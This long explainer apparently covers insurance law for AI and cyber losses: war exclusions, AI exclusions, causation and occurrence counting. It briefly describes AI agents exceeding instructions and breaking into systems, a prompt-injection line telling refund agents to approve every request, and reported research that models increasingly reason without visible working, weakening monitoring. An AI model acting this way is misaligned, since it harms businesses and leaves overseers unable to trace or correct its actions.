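In March 2026 the Court of Appeal gave three groups of war risks insurers permission to appeal, according to the barristers' chambers 7KBW. The grounds include whether the aircraft were a total loss. Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers* describes a further trial over the insurance that the airlines had arranged. For now, the law firm Browne Jacobson advises insurers to state in their policies what happens when a war risk and another risk cause a loss together.

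### When nobody knows who did it

In September 2022, explosions ruptured the Nord Stream gas pipelines under the Baltic Sea. The operator claimed €580 million from its insurers, who relied on an exclusion for damage "directly or indirectly occasioned by, happening through, or in consequence of war". Claims Journal's *Insurers Avoid $664 Million Hit From Nord Stream Pipeline Blasts* (2026) reports that the insurers won in London in July 2026, although the judge did not determine who carried out the attack.

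The judge did not need to decide who carried out the attack. According to 7KBW, she considered Russia, the United States, Ukraine and a Ukrainian group acting without its government, and found that the war would have been a significant reason for the attack in each case. The operator argued that the war was only background. The judge held that, because of the word "indirectly", the war did not have to be the main cause, as long as it was a "noticeable" one.

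In *Nord Stream AG v Lloyd's Insurance Company S.A* (2026), the pipeline operator's expert suggested that Ukraine might have attacked the pipelines even without the 2022 invasion, citing in part a report that it had made such a plan in 2014. Dame Clare Moulder reasoned that if the plan existed, nobody had carried it out during eight years without a full-scale war, which suggested that the attack would not have happened but for the war. An insurer could make the same argument about a software flaw that a state had kept in reserve and used only after a war began.

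The result looks very different from *Merck*, but the policies were worded differently. Merck's policy excluded damage "caused" by a hostile or warlike action, while Nord Stream's also excluded indirect consequences of a war. The Lloyd's Market Association's 2021 clauses used almost the same phrase as Nord Stream's policy and applied it to cyber operations as well as war. The 2023 versions kept "directly or indirectly" for war but dropped it for cyber operations, so an English court might require a closer link between a cyber operation and the loss.

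The Nord Stream reasoning works only if every plausible suspect had a reason connected to the war, which limits its use in the running example. Browne Jacobson's *Nord Stream v Lloyd's* (2026) also says, in its lessons for insurers, that war must be a significant cause in every plausible scenario. A criminal gang seeking a ransom is nearly always a plausible suspect in a cyberattack, so an insurer will usually have to prove that a state was involved.

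### The running example under each exclusion

The table shows whether each exclusion would probably apply to the attack on the 2,000 deployers, depending on who was behind it. The first three exclusions concern a deployer's own losses, and the ISO endorsement concerns other people's claims for injury or damage.

| Exclusion | Criminals acting alone | A state in peacetime, with limited disruption | A state in peacetime, disabling hospitals nationwide | A state, as part of a war |
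|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hostile or warlike action", as read in *Merck* | No | No | Probably not, unless the aim was military | Probably |
| Lloyd's No. 4 (2023) | No | No | Yes, for computers in that country | Yes |
| Lloyd's No. 1 (2023) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ISO war endorsement (2026) | No | Probably not | Unclear | Probably |

Suppose a foreign state carried out the attack in peacetime and disabled enough American hospitals to make the United States an impacted state. If 1,500 of the deployers had their affected computers there and the other 500 had theirs abroad, No. 4 would exclude $7.5 billion of the $10 billion in losses, and No. 1 would exclude all of it. Under the old wording, as the New Jersey court read it, insurers might have to pay the full $10 billion.

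Under No. 4, the online retailer's cover depends on how the attack affects others. Online shopping is probably not an essential service, so an attack that hit only retailers might never reach the threshold. If the same attack also shut down hospitals, the retailer could lose its cover even if its own damage were no worse. Lloyd's wants to limit exactly this kind of loss, but a business that buys the policy cannot control or predict how much harm others will suffer. The clause also does not define how much disruption counts as "major".

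The location of the retailer's computers also matters, because No. 4's exception covers systems that the policyholder or its service providers use outside the impacted state. If the retailer's checkout runs on a software firm's servers in Ireland, the retailer could argue that its loss is still covered, even though its staff, customers and lost sales are all in the United States. Companies often don't know which data center runs the AI model they use, so they may learn whether the exception applies only after a loss.

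The 2023 clauses exclude only "that part of any loss" that comes from an excluded event. This should help the retailer recover the $1 million in sales it lost on Monday, when the faulty update stopped its checkout before any attack. The wording helps less with Wednesday's outage, which would not have happened without both the flaw and the attack. Because the clauses lack full anti-concurrent-causation wording, the default rules would decide whether Wednesday's loss is covered, and the insurer might have to pay for it in California but not in England.

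### Who decides that a state was responsible?

Under the Lloyd's Market Association's original 2021 clauses, the "primary but not exclusive factor" in attributing a cyberattack to a state was whether the government of the country where the affected computer was located blamed another state. Until that government decided, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible and pay nothing. If the government took too long or could not decide, the insurer had to prove with other evidence that a state was responsible.

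This could have left policyholders waiting a long time. The White House and its closest intelligence allies blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack, and the indictments came more than three years after it. A small retailer that has lost $5 million may not survive that long. Governments also decide for their own reasons whether to blame another state. They may keep quiet to protect an intelligence source, avoid a quarrel with an ally, or avoid costing their own companies billions in insurance payouts.

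The Lloyd's Market Association's 2023 revision dropped the rule about withholding payment. Under the new wording, the insurer and the policyholder consider any available "objectively reasonable evidence", which may include a government's formal statement. The insurer's burden of proof does not change. The association also published versions without an attribution paragraph.

If the insurer and the policyholder disagree about the evidence, a court or arbitrator has to decide. The insurer will probably hire a firm like Kroll, and the policyholder can hire another. Government agencies may refuse to release the secret evidence behind their statements. With 2,000 deployers in many countries, separate courts could hear different experts and reach different conclusions about the same attack.

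An insurer cannot win just by showing that every other explanation is unlikely. English judges have warned against accepting whichever explanation remains, and they may decide that nobody has proved the cause. But in the Nord Stream case, the judge accepted an explosion as the likely cause of a dent in one pipeline because that explanation was plausible and the evidence supported it. 7KBW notes that she distinguished this from choosing the "least unlikely" of several improbable causes.

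AI could make attribution harder. Investigators often look for code or habits they have seen in a group's earlier attacks. If many groups use the same AI model to write their malware, those clues become less useful. This would tend to help policyholders, since the insurer has to prove that the exclusion applies.

### When a state's AI agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose a foreign intelligence agency tells an AI agent to copy files from one defense contractor. The agent finds the flaw in the software firm's product, decides it needs more access, and shuts down all 2,000 deployers in the process, though nobody at the agency wanted that.

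The 2023 clauses define a cyber operation as the use of a computer "by, at the direction of, or under the control of" a state for certain purposes, such as disrupting a system or copying information from it. A deployer could argue that the state never used the agent to disrupt the deployer's business, and that nobody controls an agent that ignores its orders. The insurer could respond with a strong argument that the agency's mission to copy the contractor's files was a cyber operation from the start, and that the deployers' losses arose from it. The definition also requires only one of the three links to a state, so an operation "by" a state may count even after the state has lost control.

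NotPetya also infected large companies in Russia, which Russia presumably did not intend. Few people would say that this made it any less a Russian attack. A court could similarly treat an AI agent that acts outside its owner's instructions as a weapon that did more damage than its owner intended.

The deployer has a stronger argument if the agency ordered no operation. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into other organizations in 2026 had no instructions to do so. If a model did the same while a government laboratory was testing it, the laboratory would be using a computer system to run a test, not to cause disruption. An insurer could still argue that the state "used" the system that caused the harm. The wording is unclear on this point, which would probably help the deployer.

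Among the older exclusions, the one in Merck's policies applied to hostile acts by a government's "agent", and the ISO endorsement mentions "military personnel or other agents". In both, "agent" most naturally means a person or organization acting for a government, and the use of the same word in "AI agent" is a coincidence. Under *Merck*, the insurer would also have to show a military action, which would be hard if the military had not meant to do anything to the deployers.

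### When a criminal uses a state's tool

Criminals sometimes get hold of software that governments wrote for their own operations. NotPetya spread partly through EternalBlue, a hacking tool developed by the US National Security Agency that leaked in April 2017. The tool's origin did not lead anyone to seriously blame the United States for NotPetya.

The 2023 clauses support the same conclusion because they depend on who used the computer system and for whom. If a gang steals a state's AI model and attacks the deployers for money, the theft does not make the gang the state's representative. Similarities between the gang's tools and the state's would be evidence about who was responsible, but not enough on their own.

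A gang that a government protects is harder to classify. Officials might ignore its crimes as long as it attacks foreigners, or occasionally suggest a target. If they only tolerated the attack, the exclusion should not apply, because they did not direct it. If they chose the software firm's product as the target and left the rest to the gang, the insurer could argue that the state directed the attack. It would need evidence of what the officials told the gang, and such conversations rarely become public.

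## What do the new AI exclusions remove?

An insurer that relies on a war exclusion has to connect the attack to a war or a state, while the exclusions that American insurers began introducing in 2026 only require it to connect the loss to AI. That is much easier in the running example, because the flaw came from a model developer's update. But some of the new exclusions are much broader than others, and the best-known one would remove little of the deployers' $10 billion.

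### Why insurers are ending silent cover

Under a policy with silent AI cover, the insurer handles an AI loss like any other. If a shop's chatbot falsely accuses a competitor of fraud, for example, the CGL insurer would treat the claim as ordinary defamation. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this to the "silent cyber" of 20 years ago, when insurers realized that their standard policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. They responded with exclusions and separate cyber policies, and are now doing the same with AI more quickly.

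Insurers mostly ignored AI when they set the premiums for these policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which found in February 2026 that CGL insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". A single mistake can also lead to many claims. In Lyons's hypothetical example, a badly calibrated AI camera system that inspects goods on a production line could pass an entire defective batch before anybody noticed.

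It is hard to say how much silent cover businesses had before the new exclusions. CSIS cites an October 2025 analysis, based on work by the broker Aon, that compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of business policy. Of the 112 combinations, it rated 13 as available, nine as limited and 90 as excluded. CSIS presents this as showing insurers' retreat from AI, though the analysis came out before the new standard exclusions took effect. Some combinations also pair a policy with a loss it would not cover whatever technology caused it. Cyber policies, for instance, rarely cover bodily injury.

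Trout and colleagues accept that exclusions correct a pricing mistake, but they object that insurers who exclude AI stop learning about it and so have no clear way back into the market.

### The standard forms

ISO wrote three optional endorsements for use from January 2026. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from an insurance agents' association, describes them:

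- **CG 40 47** removes CGL cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
- **CG 40 48** removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate ISO form that insures products and completed work.

All three use the same definition of generative AI. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines it as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. This clearly includes chatbots and coding tools. It is less clear whether it includes a system that only flags suspicious payments, although an insurer could call the flag a "response". Trout and colleagues find the definition workable for an exclusion, but note that it doesn't distinguish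 a system that only answers questions from an agent that takes actions.

The form also does not specify whose AI the exclusion applies to. If the attackers in the running example used a chatbot to find a flaw in ordinary software, an insurer could argue that the resulting injuries arose out of generative AI, even though the policyholder had never used any. Some insurers' own exclusions are narrower. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one that applies only to the use of generative AI "by the insured".

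CG 40 47 matters most to the hospital patient who received the wrong drug. If she sues the software firm, its CGL insurer could use the endorsement to refuse to cover her claim. The firm's CGL policy would not have covered the online retailer's lost sales even without the endorsement, because they involve no injury or physical damage. Most of the $10 billion consists of losses like the retailer's.

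### Berkley's wider exclusion

W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, wrote what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for D&O and E&O policies and for fiduciary liability policies, which cover people who manage employee benefit plans. According to Policyholder Pulse, a blog by lawyers for policyholders, the exclusion bars coverage for claims arising from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. It also bars coverage for claims over statements about AI, violations of AI laws, and demands that a company investigate or monitor AI risks.

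Berkley's definition of AI is wider too. Jones Day quotes it as including any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". That would cover the system that flags suspicious payments, and probably an email spam filter. The exclusion applies to use by "any person or entity", so an attacker's use of AI could also trigger it.

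According to CSIS, the insurer can invoke the exclusion if a plaintiff merely asserts that AI was involved, because the wording includes "alleged". But plaintiffs usually want the defendant to be insured, since insurance may be the only money available, so the patient's lawyer might write a complaint about careless software and never mention AI. That could work for a while, because courts often compare the complaint with the policy to decide whether an insurer must defend a lawsuit.

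In the running example, this exclusion would remove much more cover than CG 40 47. The deployers' claims against the software firm are mostly for financial loss, which falls under the firm's Tech E&O policy. If that policy contained Berkley's wording, it would probably not cover those claims or the legal costs of defending 2,000 of them.

### Filing an exclusion and using it

An insurer must usually file new policy wording with a state's regulator before using it there. CSIS cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that by April 2026 regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. CSIS also says more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Even after approval, a customer loses cover only when the insurer adds the exclusion to that customer's policy, usually at renewal.

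The most detailed count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors. It found 4,078 state-level filing records by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were already in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). One insurer that files the same form in 40 states could account for 40 of these records, so the count does not measure how many insurers or customers are involved. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) repeats the 2,369 figure, but its headline incorrectly refers to the records as policies.

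Some insurers may have filed only to keep their options open. AIG, for example, obtained permission to use an exclusion but has said it has no current plans to do so, according to CSIS. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed by Jergler (2026) in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, expects the filings to lead to wider use but thinks nobody will know how wide until policies come up for renewal. The co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI cover and would benefit from wide use of the ISO exclusions, predicted in Big “I”'s article that 95 percent of insurers would use them immediately. He seems to have been too confident, because Crawford (2026) reports in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* that not all insurers had adopted them as of May 2026.

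### What "arising out of" means

Many American courts read "arising out of" broadly. In *Mid-Century v. Lindsey* (1999), a nine-year-old boy climbed into a pickup truck through its rear window and touched a shotgun in a gun rack. The gun fired and hit a man in the next car. The Texas Supreme Court held that the injury arose out of the use of the truck. In *Utica v. American Indemnity* (2004), the same court explained that the phrase requires "but for" causation, not proximate cause.

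*Lindsey* was about a grant of cover, which courts read generously. But some courts read "arising out of" just as broadly in exclusions. In *Taurus Holdings v. United States Fidelity* (2005), cities had sued a gun maker over the cost of gun violence, and its liability policies excluded injuries arising out of its products. The Florida Supreme Court held that the exclusion applied even though other people had fired the guns. The court required a connection between the product and the injury that was more than coincidental, but it did not require proximate cause. This is a bad precedent for the software firm, because criminals also used its product to do harm.

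Courts elsewhere require more. New Jersey courts look for a "substantial nexus", or link. In *McPherson v. Michigan Mutual* (1993), the South Carolina Supreme Court held that "arising out of" in an exclusion means only "caused by". In *Partridge*, the California case about the filed-down trigger, the exclusion was for injuries arising out of the use of a vehicle. The court noted that an accident could fall within a motor policy's cover for such injuries without falling within a similarly worded exclusion in a homeowner's policy.

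Insurers can use narrower wording. In *Burlington v. NYC Transit Authority* (2017), a contractor's machine hit a live cable while digging for a New York subway project, causing an explosion. A transit employee fell from a platform while trying to get away. The transit authority had not marked the cable or switched off the power, and the contractor was not at fault. The contractor's insurer also covered the authority, but only for injuries "caused, in whole or in part, by" the contractor's acts or omissions.

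New York's highest court held that these words require proximate cause. The digging was a "but for" cause of the fall, but the authority's carelessness was the proximate cause, so the insurer did not have to cover the authority. Two judges dissented. The majority noted that ISO had dropped "arising out of" from its standard wording for such arrangements so that insurers would not have to pay for accidents that were entirely the other party's fault.

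The narrower phrase helped the insurer in *Burlington* because it limited a grant of cover, but in an AI exclusion it would help the policyholder by limiting what is excluded. An insurer could therefore argue that ISO knew the difference between the two phrases and deliberately chose the broader one for AI.

### Three accidents on a building site

Rosanes describes a contractor who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job. Whether this contractor would lose cover depends on what the AI had to do with the accident. Suppose one of these happens:

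- The contractor asks an AI model how thick a balcony's beams should be and follows its advice. The beams are too thin, and the balcony collapses on a guest.
- The AI leaves some bolts off a shopping list. A foreman notices the shortage but carries on, and the balcony collapses.
- The AI writes the estimate that wins the contract. During the work, somebody drops a hammer on a passer-by.

The table shows whether three different exclusions would probably apply.

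| Accident | "Caused by" generative AI | "Arising out of" generative AI, read broadly | "In any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong beam size | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missing bolts | Depends on how the court sees the foreman's decision | Yes | Yes |
| Dropped hammer | No | Probably not | Unclear |

Without the estimate, the contractor would not have won the job, and nobody would have been there to drop a hammer. A pure "but for" test would therefore require a court to exclude the hammer claim, but a court would more likely follow the Florida court and call the connection a coincidence. Rosanes warns that a single estimate could bring a later claim on the same project within the ISO exclusion. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, whom Rosanes quotes, says more carefully that the exclusion could apply if the AI's work "contributes to a later claim".

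The third column uses the wording that Dubose and Van Houten quote. That wording requires no causal link, so an insurer could argue that a claim about the hammer "involves" the estimate, but a court might refuse to read it so literally.

The patient's injury in the running example resembles the missing bolts. The model's flaw contributed to the injury, along with the attackers and the hospital's lack of a paper backup. A Florida court would probably apply CG 40 47 to her claim. A South Carolina court would have to decide whether the flaw or the attack caused the injury, much as it would have without the new wording.

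### How policyholders can respond

Policyholders don't have to rely only on courts reading exclusions narrowly. According to ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*, a policy may still cover an injury that could have happened without AI. If the patient also alleges that the software firm ignored ordinary security warnings, the firm's insurer may have to pay for lawyers while the parties argue about the AI part.

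The software firm could also argue, as in *Xia* or *Partridge*, that its covered negligence was enough to trigger the policy, because the ISO text has no anti-concurrent-causation clause. The firm would have to find negligence that has little to do with AI, which will be difficult if its main product is built on an AI model.

Courts have also narrowed very broad exclusions. Read literally, the standard pollution exclusion applies to almost any harmful substance. In *American States v. Koloms* (1997), a faulty furnace had released carbon monoxide in a commercial building and made people ill. The Illinois Supreme Court limited the exclusion to traditional environmental pollution, so the insurer had to defend the building's owners. A policyholder could similarly ask a court to limit an AI exclusion to typical AI failures, such as a chatbot inventing facts. This would be harder to argue, because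 AI does not yet have a familiar meaning, as pollution did, and the new forms are so recent that insurers can easily show what they meant to exclude.

Another argument is that the exclusion makes the cover illusory, meaning that the policyholder pays for almost no protection. Harrington (2026), in *AI Exclusions*, illustrates this by replacing "AI" with "computers" in Berkley's wording. Nearly every business activity now involves a computer, so a policy that excluded computers would be useless. The comparison will become more apt as companies build AI into their ordinary software.

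But courts generally call cover illusory only when an exclusion removes all or nearly all of it. A policy containing CG 40 47 still covers a contractor for the dropped hammer, and even an AI company if a visitor slips in its lobby. The argument that cover is illusory is much stronger against Berkley's exclusion in the software firm's E&O policy, because the firm sells little except AI and the exclusion would reach almost any mistake it made.

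Changing the wording before a loss is safer. Jones Day suggests asking insurers to delete vague phrases such as "arising out of" and to add exceptions for incidental uses of AI and for security failures. The security exception would help the software firm a great deal. A large firm may be able to negotiate one, but a small retailer will probably have to accept the standard form.

### Excluding the model developer's failures

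Another exclusion depends on where in the supply chain the failure began. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers limit their accumulation risk by excluding losses from failures of an upstream model, such as false outputs, outages or defects. No single policyholder can prevent these failures. The software firm's insurer would cover the firm's own mistakes but not the model developer's.

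This is a reasonable way for an insurer to limit its exposure, but it could leave policyholders with very little. The flaw in the running example began with the developer, so insurers could refuse to pay both the software firm and the retailer. The two companies would then have to seek the money from the developer. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap OpenAI's liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The retailer probably could not sue the developer at all, because its loss is purely financial.

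Trout and colleagues think such an exclusion is easy enough to write. Proving that it applies is harder, because a wrong answer from an AI product can come from the model, from the way the software firm set it up, or from both.

### Finding out whose fault it was

Suppose the software firm also sells the retailer an AI agent that handles refunds. One weekend the agent pays $2 million to people who never returned anything. The firm's E&O policy covers its own mistakes but excludes failures of the upstream model. Following the steps that Trout and colleagues describe, an investigator would:

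1. Collect the logs, to establish what customers wrote, how the agent replied, which version of the model it used, and which payments it made.
2. Give the same prompts to the model without any of the firm's software around it.
3. Check any data the firm used for fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts a model to a particular job.
4. Read the firm's standing instructions to the model, in case they pressed it to behave badly (for example, by telling it never to disappoint a customer).
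5. Check what the agent looked up before it acted, such as an out-of-date refund policy.

The second step is the most direct test, but the investigator would need to repeat it because AI models can answer the same question differently each time. If the bare model approves the false refunds in 90 attempts out of 100, the fault is probably the developer's. If it approves them in only two, the firm's instructions or data are the likelier cause. The test works best if the same version of the model is still available, but developers often replace or retire old versions.

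The firm may never have had some of the evidence. Trout and colleagues mention prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. If a fraudster put a line on a website telling refund agents to approve every request, the page may have disappeared by Monday. The loss would then have a third possible cause, and the insurer might try to rely on an exclusion for attacks instead.

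The developer may hold the best evidence. In principle, researchers could examine the model's internal processing to learn why it approved the refunds. Trout and colleagues doubt this will be practical soon, because researchers do not agree on how reliable the methods are and developers have trade secrets to protect. A developer might also be reluctant to help prove that its model was at fault, since the firm or its insurer could use the result in a lawsuit.

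Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which has helped investigators trace why a model did something. A line such as "the customer sounds upset, so I will approve this" would point towards the firm's instructions. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that this kind of evidence is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI models are declining, some of them faster than the institute had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says this oversight includes working out what happened after an incident.

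One of the institute's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the test managed only problems that would take about six minutes. A refund decision is much simpler than these problems, so an agent could make one without writing down its reasons, and even perfect logs would not contain them.

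An investigator could still see from the logs which payments the agent made, and could still rerun the prompts. But it will be harder to show why the agent acted, and an upstream exclusion often depends on that. The insurer must prove that an exclusion applies, so the uncertainty should help the software firm. It would hurt a policyholder whose policy covers only a particular kind of AI error.

Even a thorough investigation may find that both companies were at fault. Perhaps the model was slightly too willing to approve refunds and the firm's instructions made this worse. The court would then apply the rules on concurrent causes, and the firm could win in California but lose in England. Trout and colleagues expect that few claims will be large enough to justify a full investigation, so insurers and policyholders will probably settle many of them without learning the cause.

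### The AI cover that insurers do sell

Some insurers now sell affirmative AI cover, which expressly includes AI losses, either as an addition to an existing policy or as a separate one. Munich Re's head of AI insurance, whom Trout and colleagues cite, predicts that the new exclusions will create "repurchase demand", as businesses pay to get back the cover they have lost.

Testudo's policy, as Big “I” described it before its launch through Lloyd's, comes close to replacing what CG 40 47 removes. It covers bodily injury, property damage, defamation and copyright claims that result from AI outputs, as well as customers' financial losses and accidental disclosure of data. The policy is claims-made, so it covers only claims made while it is in force. Testudo's main customers are businesses that use other companies' AI, such as the hospital. It does not insure companies that develop AI, sell it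 as a service or modify a model to build a product, on the grounds that Tech E&O insurance already covers them. That assumption was reasonable until insurers such as Berkley began removing AI from E&O policies. The software firm could now be left without cover from either source.

Other insurers offer narrower products or add AI cover to existing ones. According to CSIS, the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* mentions a dedicated AI policy from Armilla, a start-up that works with Lloyd's. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some insurers in Britain are adding wording that explicitly covers AI to their main business policies, while American insurers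 concentrate on exclusions.

Rosanes nevertheless says that no "admitted" product fills the gap for American contractors. States license admitted insurers and usually review their policy wording. Much of the new AI cover comes from the less regulated surplus lines market, where Lloyd's does much of its American business. If a surplus lines insurer fails, state guaranty funds generally do not pay its policyholders' claims.

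An ordinary cyber policy may still be the most useful one for the retailer. Fenwick calls cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for AI risks, and says some insurers have added wording confirming that they cover attacks that use AI. Fenwick also warns that affirmative wording can reduce cover if it covers only listed scenarios. For example, a policy that once covered any software error might then cover only false statements by a chatbot.

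Some policies cover AI losses only up to a sublimit, which is a lower cap within the main limit. If the retailer has a $10 million cyber policy with a $500,000 sublimit for AI, it could recover a tenth of its $5 million loss, less its retention. It would then have good reason to argue that the attack was not an AI loss. A business that bought AI cover for certainty could end up in the same dispute about causes as one with an exclusion.

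The dedicated policies have low limits too. CSIS puts the maximum at $25 million to $50 million per policyholder, and Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest corporate users of AI will need 10 to 100 times as much coverage. A $50 million policy would easily cover the retailer's loss. If the software firm could find an insurer to sell it the same policy, and all 2,000 deployers won their claims against the firm, the policy would pay each of them $25,000.

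## Is one model's failure one loss or thousands?

Dividing $50 million among 2,000 deployers assumes that the software firm's policy pays its whole $50 million. Whether it does can depend on how many losses a court counts, because a liability policy often applies its retention and one of its limits to each occurrence. Suppose the firm has limits of $10 million per occurrence and $50 million per year, and owes each deployer $5 million. Leaving out defense costs, its insurer would pay:

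| Number of occurrences | With a $1 million retention | With a $10 million retention |
|---|---|---|
| One | $10 million | $10 million |
| Five, each covering 400 deployers | $50 million | $50 million |
| 2,000 | $50 million | Nothing |

With the smaller retention, the firm wants the attack to count as many occurrences, because the insurer pays only $10 million for one. With the larger retention, each deployer's $5 million falls within the retention, so the firm will argue that the attack was one occurrence and the insurer will argue that it was 2,000. The firm would do best if the losses were grouped into a few occurrences, each large enough to exceed the retention.

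Insurers can also disagree with each other about how many occurrences to count. Law Journal Newsletters' *Grouping Language in NY After GE* (2010) points out that counting the losses as a single occurrence may reduce what the first insurer in a tower pays, while making it more likely that the insurers above it must pay too. PropertyCasualty360's *Liability Outbreaks from Foodborne Illness* (2014) notes that parties have argued for one theory of how to count occurrences in one court and against it in another.

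### Counting causes

Most American courts count losses by cause, according to IRMI's *Variations on a Theme*. A few states reportedly count each injury as a separate loss, but IRMI found that courts rejected that approach in most of the cases discussing it.

A court that counts causes must still decide which cause to count. In *Mason v. Home Insurance*, an Illinois appeals court held that the cause was a restaurant's serving of contaminated food, so each serving was an occurrence. SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Courts Divided on Proper 'Occurrence' Test Involving Food Contamination Lawsuits* contrasts this with a federal judge's ruling about a meat company. The judge also looked for the cause, but found only one occurrence because the company had done nothing further wrong between one customer's illness and the next.

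The South Carolina Supreme Court's *Owners Insurance Company v. Salmonsen* (2005) offers a way to reconcile such cases. A distributor had sold defective synthetic stucco to many buyers, and its insurer owed up to $1 million for one occurrence or $2 million for several. The court found one occurrence, because the distributor had done nothing separate in each sale that made it liable. The court distinguished an earlier case in which a company had mistakenly shipped flame retardant in place of a livestock feed supplement. Each of those shipments counted as an occurrence because the liability came from careless shipping rather than a defect in the product.

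On this reasoning, the software firm's single release of a flawed update looks like one occurrence. If its engineers had instead installed the product at each deployer and carelessly left the same setting open every time, a court could count 2,000 occurrences.

New York courts are more willing to treat losses as separate. They ask whether the incidents were close in time and place, and whether they belong to one chain of causes "without intervening agents or factors". In the leading case, two walls built by the same contractors collapsed 50 minutes apart in one rainstorm, and the state's highest court counted two accidents.

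That approach was expensive for ExxonMobil, which had made a plastic resin that allegedly caused water pipes to fail. The company settled 13 lawsuits for about $10.5 million in total, but it had to pay the first $5 million of each occurrence itself, and only one settlement exceeded that amount. In *ExxonMobil Corp. v Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's, London* (2007), a trial judge in New York County ruled that the claims were separate occurrences, so the company had to bear nearly all the cost.

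Bausch & Lomb had a similar problem with more than 2,000 claims that its contact lens solutions had caused eye infections. Its policies grouped all exposure to "substantially the same general harmful conditions" into one occurrence. In *Bausch & Lomb Incorporated v. Lexington Insurance Company* (2009), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York held that this wording did not join the claims, because people had used different bottles in different places over several years and had caught different infections. *2nd Circ. Kills B&L Indemnity Bid, Not Defense Claim* (Stride, 2011) reports that an appeals court also refused to make the insurer cover the infection suits but revived the claim for defense costs.

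The software firm would have a better argument than Bausch & Lomb if the attackers hit all 2,000 deployers in one weekend. The judge also stressed that Bausch & Lomb had made its solutions exactly as it intended, whereas a security flaw is unintended. But the attackers are an intervening agent, and the deployers may be on different continents. Trout and colleagues say that tests based on time and physical distance work poorly for digital losses.

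### Wording that joins claims

Insurers and policyholders can write their own rule for joining claims, and small differences in wording matter a great deal. English policies often join claims that arise from one "event" or one "originating cause". In *Axa Reinsurance v Field* (1996), the House of Lords explained that an event happens at a particular time and place, while a cause can be a continuing state of affairs or a failure to act. A court can therefore look much further back for an originating cause than for an event.

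A narrower clause left a British banking group without cover in *Lloyds TSB v Lloyds Bank Group Insurance* (2003). Its sales staff had given bad pension advice to about 22,000 customers, who received more than £125 million in compensation. The policy had a £1 million deductible for each claim, and no customer's claim came close to that. The group argued that the claims counted as one because they all came from its failure to train the staff properly. But the clause required a single act or omission, or a related series of them. The Lords held that this meant the acts that made the group liable to each customer, so the insurers owed nothing. If the clause had said "originating cause", the poor training might well have been enough to treat the claims as one.

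American manufacturers often buy a batch clause, which treats injuries from one batch of defective products as one occurrence. Venable's *Making the Most of Your Product Liability Insurance* (2026) gives the example of three lawsuits that settle for $400,000 each under a policy with a $500,000 deductible. The insurer owes nothing if the lawsuits count as separate occurrences, but it owes $700,000 if a batch clause combines them.

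Defining the batch can be difficult, and software would make it harder:

- In a case about air ducts, the Eighth Circuit treated two product types as two batches, but held that a minor change in the raw material did not create a third (Simpson Thacher's *Eighth Circuit Rules That Batch Clause Operates to Combine All Damage* (2019)). A court might similarly treat two AI models as two batches and ignore a small update to one of them.
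- In *Allianz v. Guidant*, the clause joined only products with the same defect, identified in the same advisory memorandum. Mondaq's *Strict Interpretation of Batch Clause Upheld in Product Liability Case* reports that the court would not join claims just because they involved the same product. A security flaw usually gets a published advisory of its own. A model's general tendency to make things up does not.
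- In a dispute over alleged food contamination, Smucker and its insurer treated a batch as roughly a day's production. The insurer argued for 225 batches, which would have made Smucker bear $56.25 million per policy before receiving anything, according to the National Law Review. An AI model has no obvious equivalent of a day's production, because it produces every answer on demand.

A batch clause can also change which year's policy pays. In 2025 a Delaware court held that injury claims over a Fisher-Price infant sleeper were one occurrence because they alleged the same design defect. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Court Rules That Bodily Injury Claims Arising From Policyholder's Products* (2025) explains that the first-layer policies dated every injury to the first claim. Some of the policies above them had no such clause, so under those the court assigned each injury to the year it happened.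 A model flaw that causes harm for three years could therefore use up one year's limit in the first layer and three years' limits in higher layers without the clause.

Batch clauses usually apply to bodily injury and property damage, so they would matter more for injured hospital patients than for the retailer's lost sales. Claims for lost sales fall under Tech E&O policies, which commonly treat "related" claims as one. Courts also disagree about what "related" means. The National Law Review describes two rulings from the summer of 2025. A Montana court treated two lawsuits over rental programs in different states and years as one claim, but a Virginia court refused to combine two lawsuits over similarly negligent drug testing.

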